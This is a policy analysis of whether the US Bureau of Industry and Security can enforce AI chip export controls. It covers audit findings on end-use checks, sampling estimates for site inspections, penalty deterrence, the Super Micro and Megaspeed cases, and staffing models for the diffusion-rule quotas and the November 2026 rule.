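The inspector general's audit, published in May 2026, covers the same two years but examines how BIS chose its checks and what it did with the results. The auditors found 676 checks that the bureau's case system labeled as primarily about Russia or Belarus. That is about half the Senate staff's figure, probably because the staff counted every check in which diversion to Russia was a concern. A count of AI chip checks would also depend on how the checks were labeled.

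The auditors examined the files for 157 of the 676 checks: all 38 rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 rated favorable that the auditors picked themselves. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks, and their supervisors.

The specialists used different methods. One searched for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not mention using the bureau's guidelines for picking high-risk shipments, and one was not familiar with them. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets, because the case system could not combine data from different sources or flag shipments to check. They received rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

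In 111 of the 157 cases, or 71 percent, the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. The specialists found more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked. For seven checks they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors therefore sometimes decided on a final rating without seeing the photographs or invoices behind it.

The follow-up was slow as well. BIS officials said that a company should go on the watch list within days of an unverified check. BIS took more than a year to add 23 of the 94 companies and never added another 15, together 40 percent of the total. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS put only eight of the 94 on the public Unverified List, and specialists acknowledged that they should have nominated another 19. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead.

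BIS agreed with four of the inspector general's six recommendations, including those for written procedures, training and controls on follow-up. It blamed the delays on the heavy workload after the invasion of Ukraine, and some of the missed nominations on staff turnover. It declined to commission a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on the tools, and the auditors accepted that.

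The auditors and the bureau still disagreed about how many checks to make. The auditors wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary number would encourage staff to rush. It also argued that its checks were effective because almost 20 percent of the Russia checks had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. Officers found signs of a violation in under 6 percent of the 676 checks and could not tell in another 14 percent.

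The findings on record-keeping and follow-up carry over to AI chips better than some of the others, because the bureau uses the same case system and watch list for every product. A Polish buyer that failed a check under the diffusion rule could have kept buying chips for months before the bureau added it to the watch list. If the bureau never put the buyer on the Unverified List, its suppliers could have kept using the exception for small orders.

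Choosing which shipments to check is less of a problem with AI chips. Russian buyers wanted cheap components that pass through thousands of distributors, and a senior BIS official compared finding them to finding "a needle in a haystack". Servers with eight H100s are expensive and heavy, and few companies sell them in quantity. The diffusion rule would also have given specialists licenses to work from and, for approved operators, lists of chips by facility. But American shipping records would have been less useful than they were for Russia, since many AI chips never enter the United States.

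The audit also describes the bureau in 2022 and 2023. BIS has promised improvements since then, but an earlier promise gives some reason for caution. In 2020 the same office found that specialists used different methods to choose which shipments to check, and BIS agreed to write procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data in the case system but not how to choose shipments.

### How many sites would officers need to visit?

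BIS could have used a simple calculation to set the number of checks. Suppose that 5 percent of the sites with controlled chips have lost some of them. If BIS visits ten sites at random, the chance that all ten are in order is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one problem. With 60 visits, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

| Random visits | Chance of finding a problem if officers always notice | If they notice half the time |
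|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 119 | More than 99% | 95% |

The last column shows how replica servers could affect these odds. If officers notice only half of the losses, BIS has to visit twice as many sites for the same assurance. Better training for officers could therefore help as much as doubling their number.

Finding one problem is also a modest goal. If 50 of 1,000 sites had lost chips, 60 visits would find three of those sites on average. The other 47 would go unnoticed unless investigators traced them from the first three.

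Specialists can improve the odds by choosing sites that look suspicious. If one in five of the sites they pick has lost chips, ten visits have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one such site. It would take about 44 random visits to have the same chance. The improvement depends on how well specialists choose sites, so it matters that the eight specialists had no common method.

BIS can also use random visits to estimate how much diversion there is. If officers visited 60 randomly chosen sites, inspected them well and found nothing wrong, BIS could be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of all sites had lost chips. It cannot learn this from checks on suspicious companies. The lack of such data is one reason outside estimates are so wide. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) presents an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist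 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Sixty visits would be about 3 percent of the checks BIS made in 2025, or less than half the number an average officer made that year. Even if each took ten times as long as an ordinary check, they would occupy four or five officers, which is a large share of a team of 12 but manageable for a team of 25. A separate sample for each country would require far more visits. If five Southeast Asian countries each needed sixty, the Singapore office would have to make 300 a year.

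### Large data centers and small buyers

BIS could probably have visited every one of the largest buyers' sites once a year, instead of checking a sample. There are few data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips, and they are hard to hide. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the first Polish buyer's 2,500 servers would draw about 25 megawatts, and the local power company would notice if half of them disappeared.

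A large operator could still lose a small part of its stock without anyone noticing from outside. If 125 of the 2,500 servers in a building (5 percent) were missing, the building would look full and use almost as much electricity as before. An officer who chose 60 serial numbers at random and asked to see those machines running would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This check would take a day or two, compared with a week or more for a full count.

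Small orders are harder to check. The diffusion rule made an exception for them, allowing each buyer up to 1,700 chips a year. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists this exception among the major gaps in the controls. An order just below the size that required advance notice, about 200 H100s, would fill 25 servers, which fit in a few racks in an ordinary office building. A truck could take them away in one night. The buyer's certificate did not give a chip count, so BIS might not have known how many servers to look for.

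If 300 buyers each took 200 chips, they would have 60,000 in total, more than Poland's whole quota. Visiting each buyer once a year would have taken about a sixth of the checks BIS made in 2025. The distance between buyers is a bigger obstacle than the number of visits. An officer in Frankfurt can visit five buyers in Warsaw in a week, but might spend the same week reaching two buyers in two African capitals.

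However, smugglers who rely on small orders need many front companies, which makes random visits more likely to find one. To collect 10,000 chips, the low end of the estimate for 2024, they would need 50 buyers with 200 chips each. If those were 50 of the 300 buyers, ten random visits would find at least one about 84 percent of the time. A front company is also easier to expose than a real data center with a few servers missing, because it may have no server room. Smugglers could reduce this risk by buying the same number of chips through six companies, each ordering up to the limit. Ten random visits would then find at least one of the six only about 18 percent of the time. Orders that large required advance notice by email, so BIS would have known which buyers to visit first if someone had read the notices.

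## Could the bureau investigate and punish violations?

The bureau has won large penalties from large companies, and its agents helped bring what it calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. But its agents averaged 26 cases each, according to its fiscal 2026 budget request. Former officials also allege that Commerce Department leaders obstructed investigations into chip smuggling in 2025.

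### From a lead to a penalty

A case usually starts with a lead from shipping data, a tip, a company's own disclosure or an end-use check. Suppose an officer visits the first Polish buyer and finds that 625 of its 2,500 servers, containing 5,000 chips, are missing. A specialist opens a lead, and a special agent assesses whether it deserves a full investigation. The agent then asks the supplier for sales records, traces shipments and payments, and tries to interview the buyer's managers, which would require help from the Polish authorities.

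The agent also has to find out whether the managers knew they were breaking the law. They may have sold the servers to a smuggler, or they may have moved them to a sister company without realizing they needed a license. The government can respond in four main ways, which require different amounts of proof.

| Response | Who decides | What officials must establish | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
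| Warning letter | BIS | A likely violation that doesn't merit a penalty | 455 (fiscal year) |
| Civil penalty | BIS, usually through a settlement | A violation, even an unintended one | 53 administrative actions (fiscal year) |
| Prosecution | Justice Department and the courts | A willful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | 65 convictions (fiscal year) |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | A risk to national security or foreign policy | 142 additions (calendar year) |

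According to its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025. It also issued 29 orders denying export privileges to people and companies after criminal convictions.

BIS sent more than eight warning letters for every administrative action it completed. A warning is a reasonable response to a first mistake by a company that has fixed the problem. It is also an easy way to close a case that nobody has time to finish, and the totals don't show how often BIS sent warnings for that reason.

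Adding a company to the Entity List requires the least proof. The committee can act on a risk without proving that the company broke any rule. The bureau must publish a rule before the listing takes effect, and suppliers then need a license to supply the company with anything covered by the export regulations.

### How many cases can an agent handle?

In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its average agent had 26 cases and 19 leads, a workload it described as "far above comparable agencies". It didn't name those agencies or give their figures, and because it was requesting money, it had an incentive to make the workload look heavy. Some of the 26 cases may have needed little work because they were waiting for a prosecutor or a foreign government.

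Even so, 26 cases are a lot for one agent if they are complicated. An agent who works 1,800 hours a year and ignores all 19 leads has about 69 hours for each case, or less than two weeks of work. Tracing the Polish buyer's missing servers through several companies and countries would take much longer. The agent would have to neglect other cases to do it, and the government generally has only five years from a violation to bring charges or seek a civil penalty.

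If the number of agents grew in proportion to Export Enforcement's funded positions and the number of cases stayed the same, the average caseload would fall to about 21 per agent at the 299 positions of fiscal 2026 and about 10 at the 669 requested for 2027. It would probably fall by less, because more agents and more inspections abroad would produce more cases.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement officials were "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than they could handle. The bureau doesn't publish the number of leads that agents close without looking at them, which would be a better test of that claim than the average caseload.

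### What the penalty totals show

Total penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which the bureau presents as evidence of much stronger enforcement.

| Calendar year | Civil penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Indictments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | 112 |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | 162 |

One company accounts for most of the increase in civil penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million over exports to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. Without Cadence, civil penalties would have been about $13 million, only slightly more than in 2024.

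Kessler testified that in 2026 the bureau had already doubled the previous year's civil penalties, but again a single settlement was enough to do that. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum in its case.

The year 2024 was also an unusually low starting point. The administration's comparison with "the Biden administration" covers only that administration's last year. In 2023 the bureau imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a hard drive maker, for sales to Huawei, so the 2025 total was close to what the bureau had obtained from one company two years earlier.

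Other large companies learn from large settlements that violations can be expensive, but settlements are weak evidence of a smuggler's chance of getting caught. The number of indictments is a better guide to that chance, and it rose by 45 percent. However, many of the cases probably began before 2025, and the chance of being caught would have risen only if smuggling grew more slowly than indictments did.

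Few of these results seem to involve AI chips. None of the first ten convictions in the bureau's list for fiscal 2025 does; they include cases about guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, a grinding machine for Russia and the export of stolen cars. For chip smuggling, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a much smaller figure, which counts charges rather than convictions. They said in a joint statement on November 16 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump took office.

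### The Super Micro case

The largest of the chip cases became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China without licenses. Super Micro, an American company, made the servers, which allegedly went through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and was a senior executive and board member. The others are Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Each faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. BIS agents jointly led the investigation.

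If each server had eight chips and cost $300,000, $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips. That is more H100s than Poland's three-year quota would have allowed, and well above the low estimate of 10,000 chips for all smuggling into China in 2024. If the charges are true, one group moved so much computing power that a country's official total would not show how much the country had.

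The case shows that the bureau can help build a major prosecution, but also that a scheme can grow very large before anyone stops it. The bureau's annual report doesn't date the first shipment, so it doesn't show how long detection took. Buying and shipping thousands of servers takes more than a week, however, and the replica servers were allegedly ready for inspectors by December 2025, only three months before the charges. The agents may already have been suspicious by then, in which case the inspection was part of an investigation already under way.

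### When would a penalty deter a smuggler?

A smuggler who cares only about money will compare the profit with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Kessler said that too many companies used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business", which implies that their expected penalties were smaller than their profits.

Suppose a buyer pays $30 million for 1,000 H100s and secretly resells them to a Chinese company for $45 million, making a $15 million profit. These prices are made up. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for a large sale is twice the value of the transaction, or $90 million here.

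| Chance of paying the maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Profit left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 10% | $9 million | $6 million |
| 20% | $18 million | None (a $3 million loss) |

The smuggler breaks even if the chance of paying the maximum penalty is one in six. The size of the order doesn't change this, because the profit and the maximum penalty both grow in proportion to it. A higher resale price raises the break-even chance. If the Chinese company paid $60 million, the profit would be $30 million and the maximum penalty $120 million, so the chance would have to exceed one in four for smuggling to lose money on average.

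The government can collect a penalty only if an officer visits the buyer, the officer notices the missing chips and an agent finishes the case. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50, 50 and 40 percent. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, and smuggling is profitable. If the bureau hired enough agents to finish 80 percent of its cases, the overall chance would double to 20 percent without any more inspections, and smuggling would lose money.

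Raising the penalty wouldn't work as well. With a 10 percent chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be over $150 million to wipe out the profit, far above the legal maximum. Congress could raise the limit, but a front company that has already moved its money abroad won't pay $90 million or $150 million. If the company is put on the Entity List, its owner can also abandon it and register another.

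The threat of prison matters more to smugglers than civil penalties do, provided that the United States can arrest them. Officials can also seize their chips if they act in time. Civil penalties are a much stronger deterrent for an established company with assets, a reputation and a need for future licenses. This may be why the bureau's largest penalties have all come from such companies.

### The Megaspeed allegations

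The bureau's handling of Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, has become the main test of whether its leaders wanted to enforce the chip controls. The two departments gave their account of the case in the November 16 statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

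BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit and after Nvidia's ties to the company had become a public scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to blacklist it (Mollman, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026). Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that the bureau should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. He also said blame for chips rerouted to China would "absolutely" fall on Lutnick, Kessler and the wider administration (Cameron, *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*, 2026).

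Other former officials made the broader accusation, in CBS News's *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A second CBS investigation, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on December 3, described investigators so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. Dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that cases had "died inside Commerce."

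The department's joint statement credited its "excellent work" under Lutnick for the Megaspeed investigation and cited the 17 defendants and the higher penalties. It came out before the second CBS report, so it doesn't address the claim about dozens of stalled cases. It also doesn't explain the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed.

Some of the delay may have an innocent explanation. Investigators often avoid public action that would warn a suspect, but Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company may have made a listing seem less urgent, but Megaspeed could still have tried to buy from resellers, and a listing would have bound them too.

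Members of Congress also want to know whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Kessler had authorized this. Two House Democrats cited the report in a letter to Lutnick. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and had told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". Teter testified that he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

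The dates of the investigation, the visit and the listing are well established, as is Nvidia's contact with investigators. The claim that leaders obstructed dozens of cases rests mainly on former officials' accounts. Some chip cases went ahead, as the 17 defendants show, but that doesn't disprove the claim, since other cases could have stalled at the same time. It isn't established that Megaspeed diverted chips. BIS's listing cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

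Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. He agreed to a new date after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena him (Lotz, 2026, *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*).

### The Entity List slowdown

BIS added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022, 465 in 2023 and 142 in 2025. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in late July 2026, Warren wrote that BIS had added none since October 9, 2025. BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in November, as Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

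According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a committee of several departments had approved listing more than 100 Chinese companies by June 2026, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, not because it lacked staff. Officials had already gathered the evidence and reached a decision, so they mostly just had to publish a rule.

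The administration also suspended a rule that would have made the list harder to evade. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own at least half of. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until the suspension ends, a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary unless some other control applies.

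Since late 2025, a lack of willingness has limited additions to the Entity List more than a lack of money. The bureau lost about a fifth of its staff after 2024, but that can't explain a fall from 465 additions a year to none for more than nine months. It is less clear which limit mattered more for investigations. Judging by their caseloads, agents would probably have struggled to pursue every serious lead even with full support from their leaders. But if the former officials are right, hiring more agents in 2025 would mainly have added stalled cases.

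The officials who wrote the diffusion rule had been willing to blacklist hundreds of companies a year, but they would probably have had too few staff to enforce the rule. They had 247 enforcement positions to cover every kind of controlled export, and the rule would have given those employees many more buyers to investigate.

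## Could the bureau have run the quotas?

The quotas would probably have added only a few percent to the number of license applications the bureau decides each year. But some of the added applications would have taken far longer than a routine one, and officials would also have had to track the totals, inspect buyers and pursue violations.

### What supporters and critics said

The officials who wrote the rule expected it to remove routine work. In its January 2025 fact sheet, the Biden White House wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below the limit of about 1,700 chips and would need no license. Large operators would qualify once and then buy without a license for each shipment. BIS had made the same argument for an approval program for data centers that began in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a "thorough" review of each operator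 and expected to reduce "licensing burdens" by replacing many licenses with one authorization. BIS expanded that program in the diffusion rule less than four months after it began, so officials had little time to learn whether it saved any work.

The Trump administration and much of the industry thought the rule was too complicated, as well as wrong in its aims. Mooney, the bureau's acting head of regulatory policy, told the June 2025 advisory committee meeting that the new leaders thought some controls were getting complex and wanted staff to "make things simpler wherever possible." He added that the security concerns behind the rule would not go away. On capacity, one exporter at the meeting said that the department requires a license because it wants to know about an activity, so companies apply, "and then you can't get the license," according to Export Compliance Daily.

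The rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register and contradicts itself in places, so it is fair to call it complex. But much of the complexity came from exceptions and approval programs that the bureau included partly to save work. A license requirement with no exceptions would have been much easier to understand, but it would have overwhelmed the bureau with applications for small orders.

Some analysts supported the chip controls but doubted that the bureau could afford to enforce them. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that the bureau had "serious gaps" in its capacity to enforce them at scale. In *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, Hammond (2024) expected the problem to grow even if the rules stayed the same, because the bureau had based its threshold on the performance of leading chips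 in 2022 and 2023, and more chips would cross it as the technology improved. He supported the bureau's request for $223.4 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress provided $191 million.

Hammond thought the bureau needed better technology above all, because its agents worked with "Google searches and giant spreadsheets." The inspector general's later findings on hand searches and spreadsheets support him. Hammond testified eight months before the diffusion rule, so he was not judging the quotas, but the rule would have given the same agents many more buyers to watch. In comments published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in June 2026, the think tank's Jack Burnham made a related criticism of the Trump administration. He objected that new guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries came without any new means of enforcement, and he wanted "stronger, more clearly enforceable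 controls."

### An illustrative workload model

The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. If each of 100 quota countries had produced 20 more a year, the bureau would have had 2,000 extra applications, an increase of about 7 percent. At 100 per country, the increase would have been 10,000, or about a third. BIS's paperwork estimate was 800 submissions, which would have added less than 3 percent. The per-country volumes are assumptions, as are the review times below.

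The size of the quotas makes 10,000 applications a year unlikely. A buyer needed no license for its first 26.9 million TPP in a year, so most licensed orders would probably have been at least that large. Twenty-nine such orders would nearly have filled a country's three-year quota. If all 100 countries had filled their quotas this way, BIS would have approved nearly 1,000 licenses a year, close to its estimate of 800. Smaller top-up orders, resales, larger quotas and refused applications could have raised the number of applications to 2,000 a year. To reach 10,000, companies would have had to file a great many small applications or keep applying after the quotas were full.

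BIS has also predicted few applications from another broad rule. It estimated that suspending its restrictions on companies owned by Entity List firms would mean 245 fewer applications over a year, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*. The comparison is loose, because companies have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal, whereas officials would have presumed approval under the quotas.

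Even 10,000 extra applications would have brought the 2025 total to only about 40,500, roughly what the bureau seems to have processed in 2024. The time each application takes matters more than the number of applications. If all of the roughly 204 people in Export Administration had spent an 1,800-hour year only on licensing, they would have had less than ten hours for each of the 37,943 applications the bureau processed in fiscal 2023. The real average must have been lower, since many of them had other duties. Tracing a data center's owners and assessing its security plans would take much longer.

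This table shows how many full-time reviewers the extra applications would have required.

| Extra applications a year | 10 hours each | 40 hours each | 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (BIS's estimate) | 4 | 18 | 44 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 44 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 222 | 556 |

The range is enormous. The lowest figure is a few new hires, and the highest is more people than the whole bureau employed.

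A mix of easy and hard cases is more realistic. If 1,800 of the 2,000 applications took ten hours each and the other 200 took a hundred, the bureau would have needed 21 more reviewers, and the 200 hard cases would have taken more than half their time. Twenty-one people is about a tenth of Export Administration's staff, but the bureau could not have spread the work evenly, because an officer who licenses firearms can't easily judge an application for a computing cluster. The bureau does not publish how many officers handle AI chips. If ten did, the new work would have tripled their load.

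The model leaves out the time of reviewers at Defense, Energy and State, who would have seen many of the same files.

Approving operators in advance would have saved work only if each approval replaced enough ordinary licenses. Suppose BIS needs 300 hours to approve an operator and 40 hours a year to read its four reports, for a total of 420 hours over three years. If an ordinary license for a data center takes 40 hours, approval saves time only when it replaces at least 11 licenses in that period.

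Without a universal approval, an American cloud company building in ten countries might apply for 30 licenses in three years. Reviewing them would take BIS 1,200 hours, 780 more than granting the universal approval. A Polish operator with one site might apply for six licenses in the same period. Reviewing those would take 240 hours, 180 fewer than approving the operator. The paper's argument was therefore strongest for the big American cloud companies. It was weaker for operators based in quota countries, which needed a separate approval for each country.

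### Counting, deciding, checking and punishing

Keeping the count would have been the easiest of the four jobs. A few people with a decent database could have added up the few thousand license figures a year. The certificates for small orders would not have required many more staff. If BIS had received 10,000 a year and spent 15 minutes on each, they would have taken 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. The bureau would first have had to build the database and settle the counting questions that the rule left open.

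The bureau could probably have decided most applications too, but with growing delays. Decisions already took an average of 60 days in 2024. If the licensing staff had no time to spare and their work grew by 10 percent, they would fall about five weeks further behind in a year. The average wait would then approach 100 days, which is over the legal limit.

Officials could have kept up by examining applications less closely. The presumption of approval would have made that tempting, because an officer who found nothing wrong after a quick look could approve the license. On-time decisions would therefore not have shown that the bureau was running the quotas well.

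Checking would have been manageable at the largest data centers but poor for small buyers scattered across some 150 countries.

The bureau would probably have done worst at punishing violations, because its agents already had heavy caseloads and a front company might have closed before they began investigating it.

### Was 120 days enough to prepare?

BIS published the diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies 120 days to comply. It said the delay would give them time to learn the rule and comment on it, but did not mention the time its own staff would need. It set a later date, January 15, 2026, for only three paragraphs in a supplement to its application rules.

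The bureau needed different parts of the system at different times. It needed the database and guidance on how to count by May 15, when companies would have to start complying with the license requirement. It needed reviewers earlier, because at the 2024 average processing time, a company that wanted a license by May 15 would have had to apply by the middle of March. Inspections could have started later, since many buyers would have taken months to install their chips, and most penalties would have come years later.

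A willing administration could probably have started a basic count in 120 days. It could hardly have hired and trained many new reviewers in that time, especially without new money. It would also have struggled to negotiate security assurances with governments that wanted larger quotas, so the first countries to fill theirs might have waited a long time for an increase.

The administration that took over in January 2025 had other priorities. Mooney said the bureau had published few rules because its new leaders were still assessing "what lines up with their priorities." Kessler did not arrive until March, when half of the 120 days had passed. Any rule that takes effect during a change of president risks the same problem, however many people the agency employs.

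### The guidance of May 2026

BIS never ran the quotas, but it has since had to manage smaller changes in chip licensing. Its announcement that it would not enforce the diffusion rule left exporters unsure whether they still needed licenses to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. More than a year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS answered that they did.

Burnham traces the requirement to the diffusion rule and argues that canceling enforcement created a loophole. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the requirement to November 2023, which fits the bureau's earlier rules. Exporters who sold to these subsidiaries without a license were therefore probably breaking a rule that had never lapsed. Burnham has a stronger case in criticizing the bureau for leaving exporters in doubt while orders from Southeast Asia surged.

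BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using their chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define the term or give a timetable. An operator that had bought chips without a license might have been unsure whether it qualified.

A bureau that took a year to answer one question would have had great trouble with the diffusion rule, which left dozens of questions open. But a staff shortage is only one possible reason for the delay. In June 2025, Mooney expected the formal rescission "fairly soon" because it had reached a second round of review by other departments, but it appeared 17 months later. If officials kept expecting a new rule to settle the question, they may have seen little point in issuing guidance.

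Companies were also getting less help from the bureau. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes less public engagement and slower licensing, and lists staff turnover and the government shutdown among the reasons. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes the department stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination would have suited the diffusion rule poorly, because exporters and buyers had to work out for themselves whether they qualified for an exception.

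### The Emirates' new status

In July 2026, BIS issued a final rule that treated the United Arab Emirates more favorably, according to Miller & Chevalier. Senator Warren wrote that the change let the Abu Dhabi company G42 obtain advanced chips without a license. Under the diffusion rule, the Emirates would have had a quota, and G42 would have needed licenses or approval as a national validated end user.

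If the Emirates had produced 100 applications a year at 40 hours each, removing them all would have freed about two reviewers. The bureau would then have had to rely more on checks after delivery.

The change shows how quickly an administration can raise or lower the demand for licenses. It followed a technology agreement between the two governments, so it is not evidence that the bureau was trying to reduce its workload. A government running the quotas could have shortened its queue by exempting a few large buyers, but it would have given up control over much of the computing power the quotas were meant to limit.

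### The November 2026 rule

The rule that replaced the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, is the closest thing to a test of the bureau's ability to license data centers. BIS added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American-owned companies are exempt in return for reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If 30 exporters had to file them, BIS would receive 360 a year.

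The rule also requires a license for chips going to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The requirement extends to customers from Macau and all arms-embargoed countries. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

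Licensing officers have little experience with cases involving remote computing. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its regulations and confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials now have to judge what a data center's customers are doing as well as where its chips are.

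They also have to decide which data centers to count together. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia to a Chinese company. Neither site reaches the threshold, but together they provide about 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a license if the sites are linked. If the Chinese company instead rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, it would have 2,100 chips, and none of the operators would seem to need a license. An official would have to compare all three operators' customer records to notice the combined total.

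A data center that starts renting enough computing power to Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs a license then, even if it receives no new shipment. BIS expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, and it will review applications case by case, which is likely to take longer than reviewing them under a presumption of approval. Commerce has also promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may restrict their imports or tighten their access to chips.

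The five countries alone might produce a manageable number of applications. If each produced 100 a year, the bureau would need about 11 people to review all 500 at 40 hours per case. The rest of the demand is harder to estimate because nobody has published a count of the data centers elsewhere that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

When BIS announced the rule, it mentioned no new staff or money. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Other departments can evidently help with a shortage of rule writers, but the applications still go to BIS, and the rule directs companies' questions to two BIS officials. Neither was among the four officials BIS had listed for questions about the diffusion rule less than two years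 earlier.

The new rule is easier to administer than the quotas in some ways, because it singles out five countries instead of about 150, exempts American companies there, and requires no running total for each country. It is harder in other ways, because officials have to judge remote use and the bureau has lost many of its experienced licensing staff.

If the bureau properly examines and decides most of the applications from existing data centers by the February 17, 2027 deadline, it will have shown that a small staff can handle difficult data center cases. A large backlog would be harder to interpret, because it could result from the staff losses after 2024 or from another decision to hold back China applications.

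## What would a worldwide compute regime need in order to be enforced?

Any authority that licenses AI chips worldwide, whether an American bureau or an international organization, has to decide on applications, keep count of the chips, check recipients and punish breaches. The number of staff it needs depends more on how many countries, buyers, shipments and buildings it has to deal with individually than on how many chips there are.

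### What makes the workload grow

An official can review an order for 20,000 chips almost as quickly as one for 2,000. But officials must deal with another government for every extra country, trace the owners of every extra buyer, and visit every extra building. The table compares two systems that each cover 150 countries, one controlling both small and large orders and the other only large ones. All the quantities and hours are assumptions.

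| Task | Hours each | Number, all orders | Total hours | Number, large orders | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a government | 200 | 150 | 30,000 | 150 | 30,000 |
| Vet a buyer | 40 | 3,000 | 120,000 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Decide on a shipment | 10 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Inspect a site | 30 | 3,000 | 90,000 | 300 | 9,000 |
| All tasks | | | 300,000 | | 49,000 |

If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the first system needs 167 people and the second needs 27. Neither figure would change much if every buyer ordered twice as many chips.

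The higher threshold saves work by leaving out 2,900 buyers. If each had 500 chips, the authority would not know about 1.45 million chips. That may be acceptable if the aim is to know about every cluster large enough to train a leading model, but it is a serious gap if the aim is to keep advanced chips out of a particular country.

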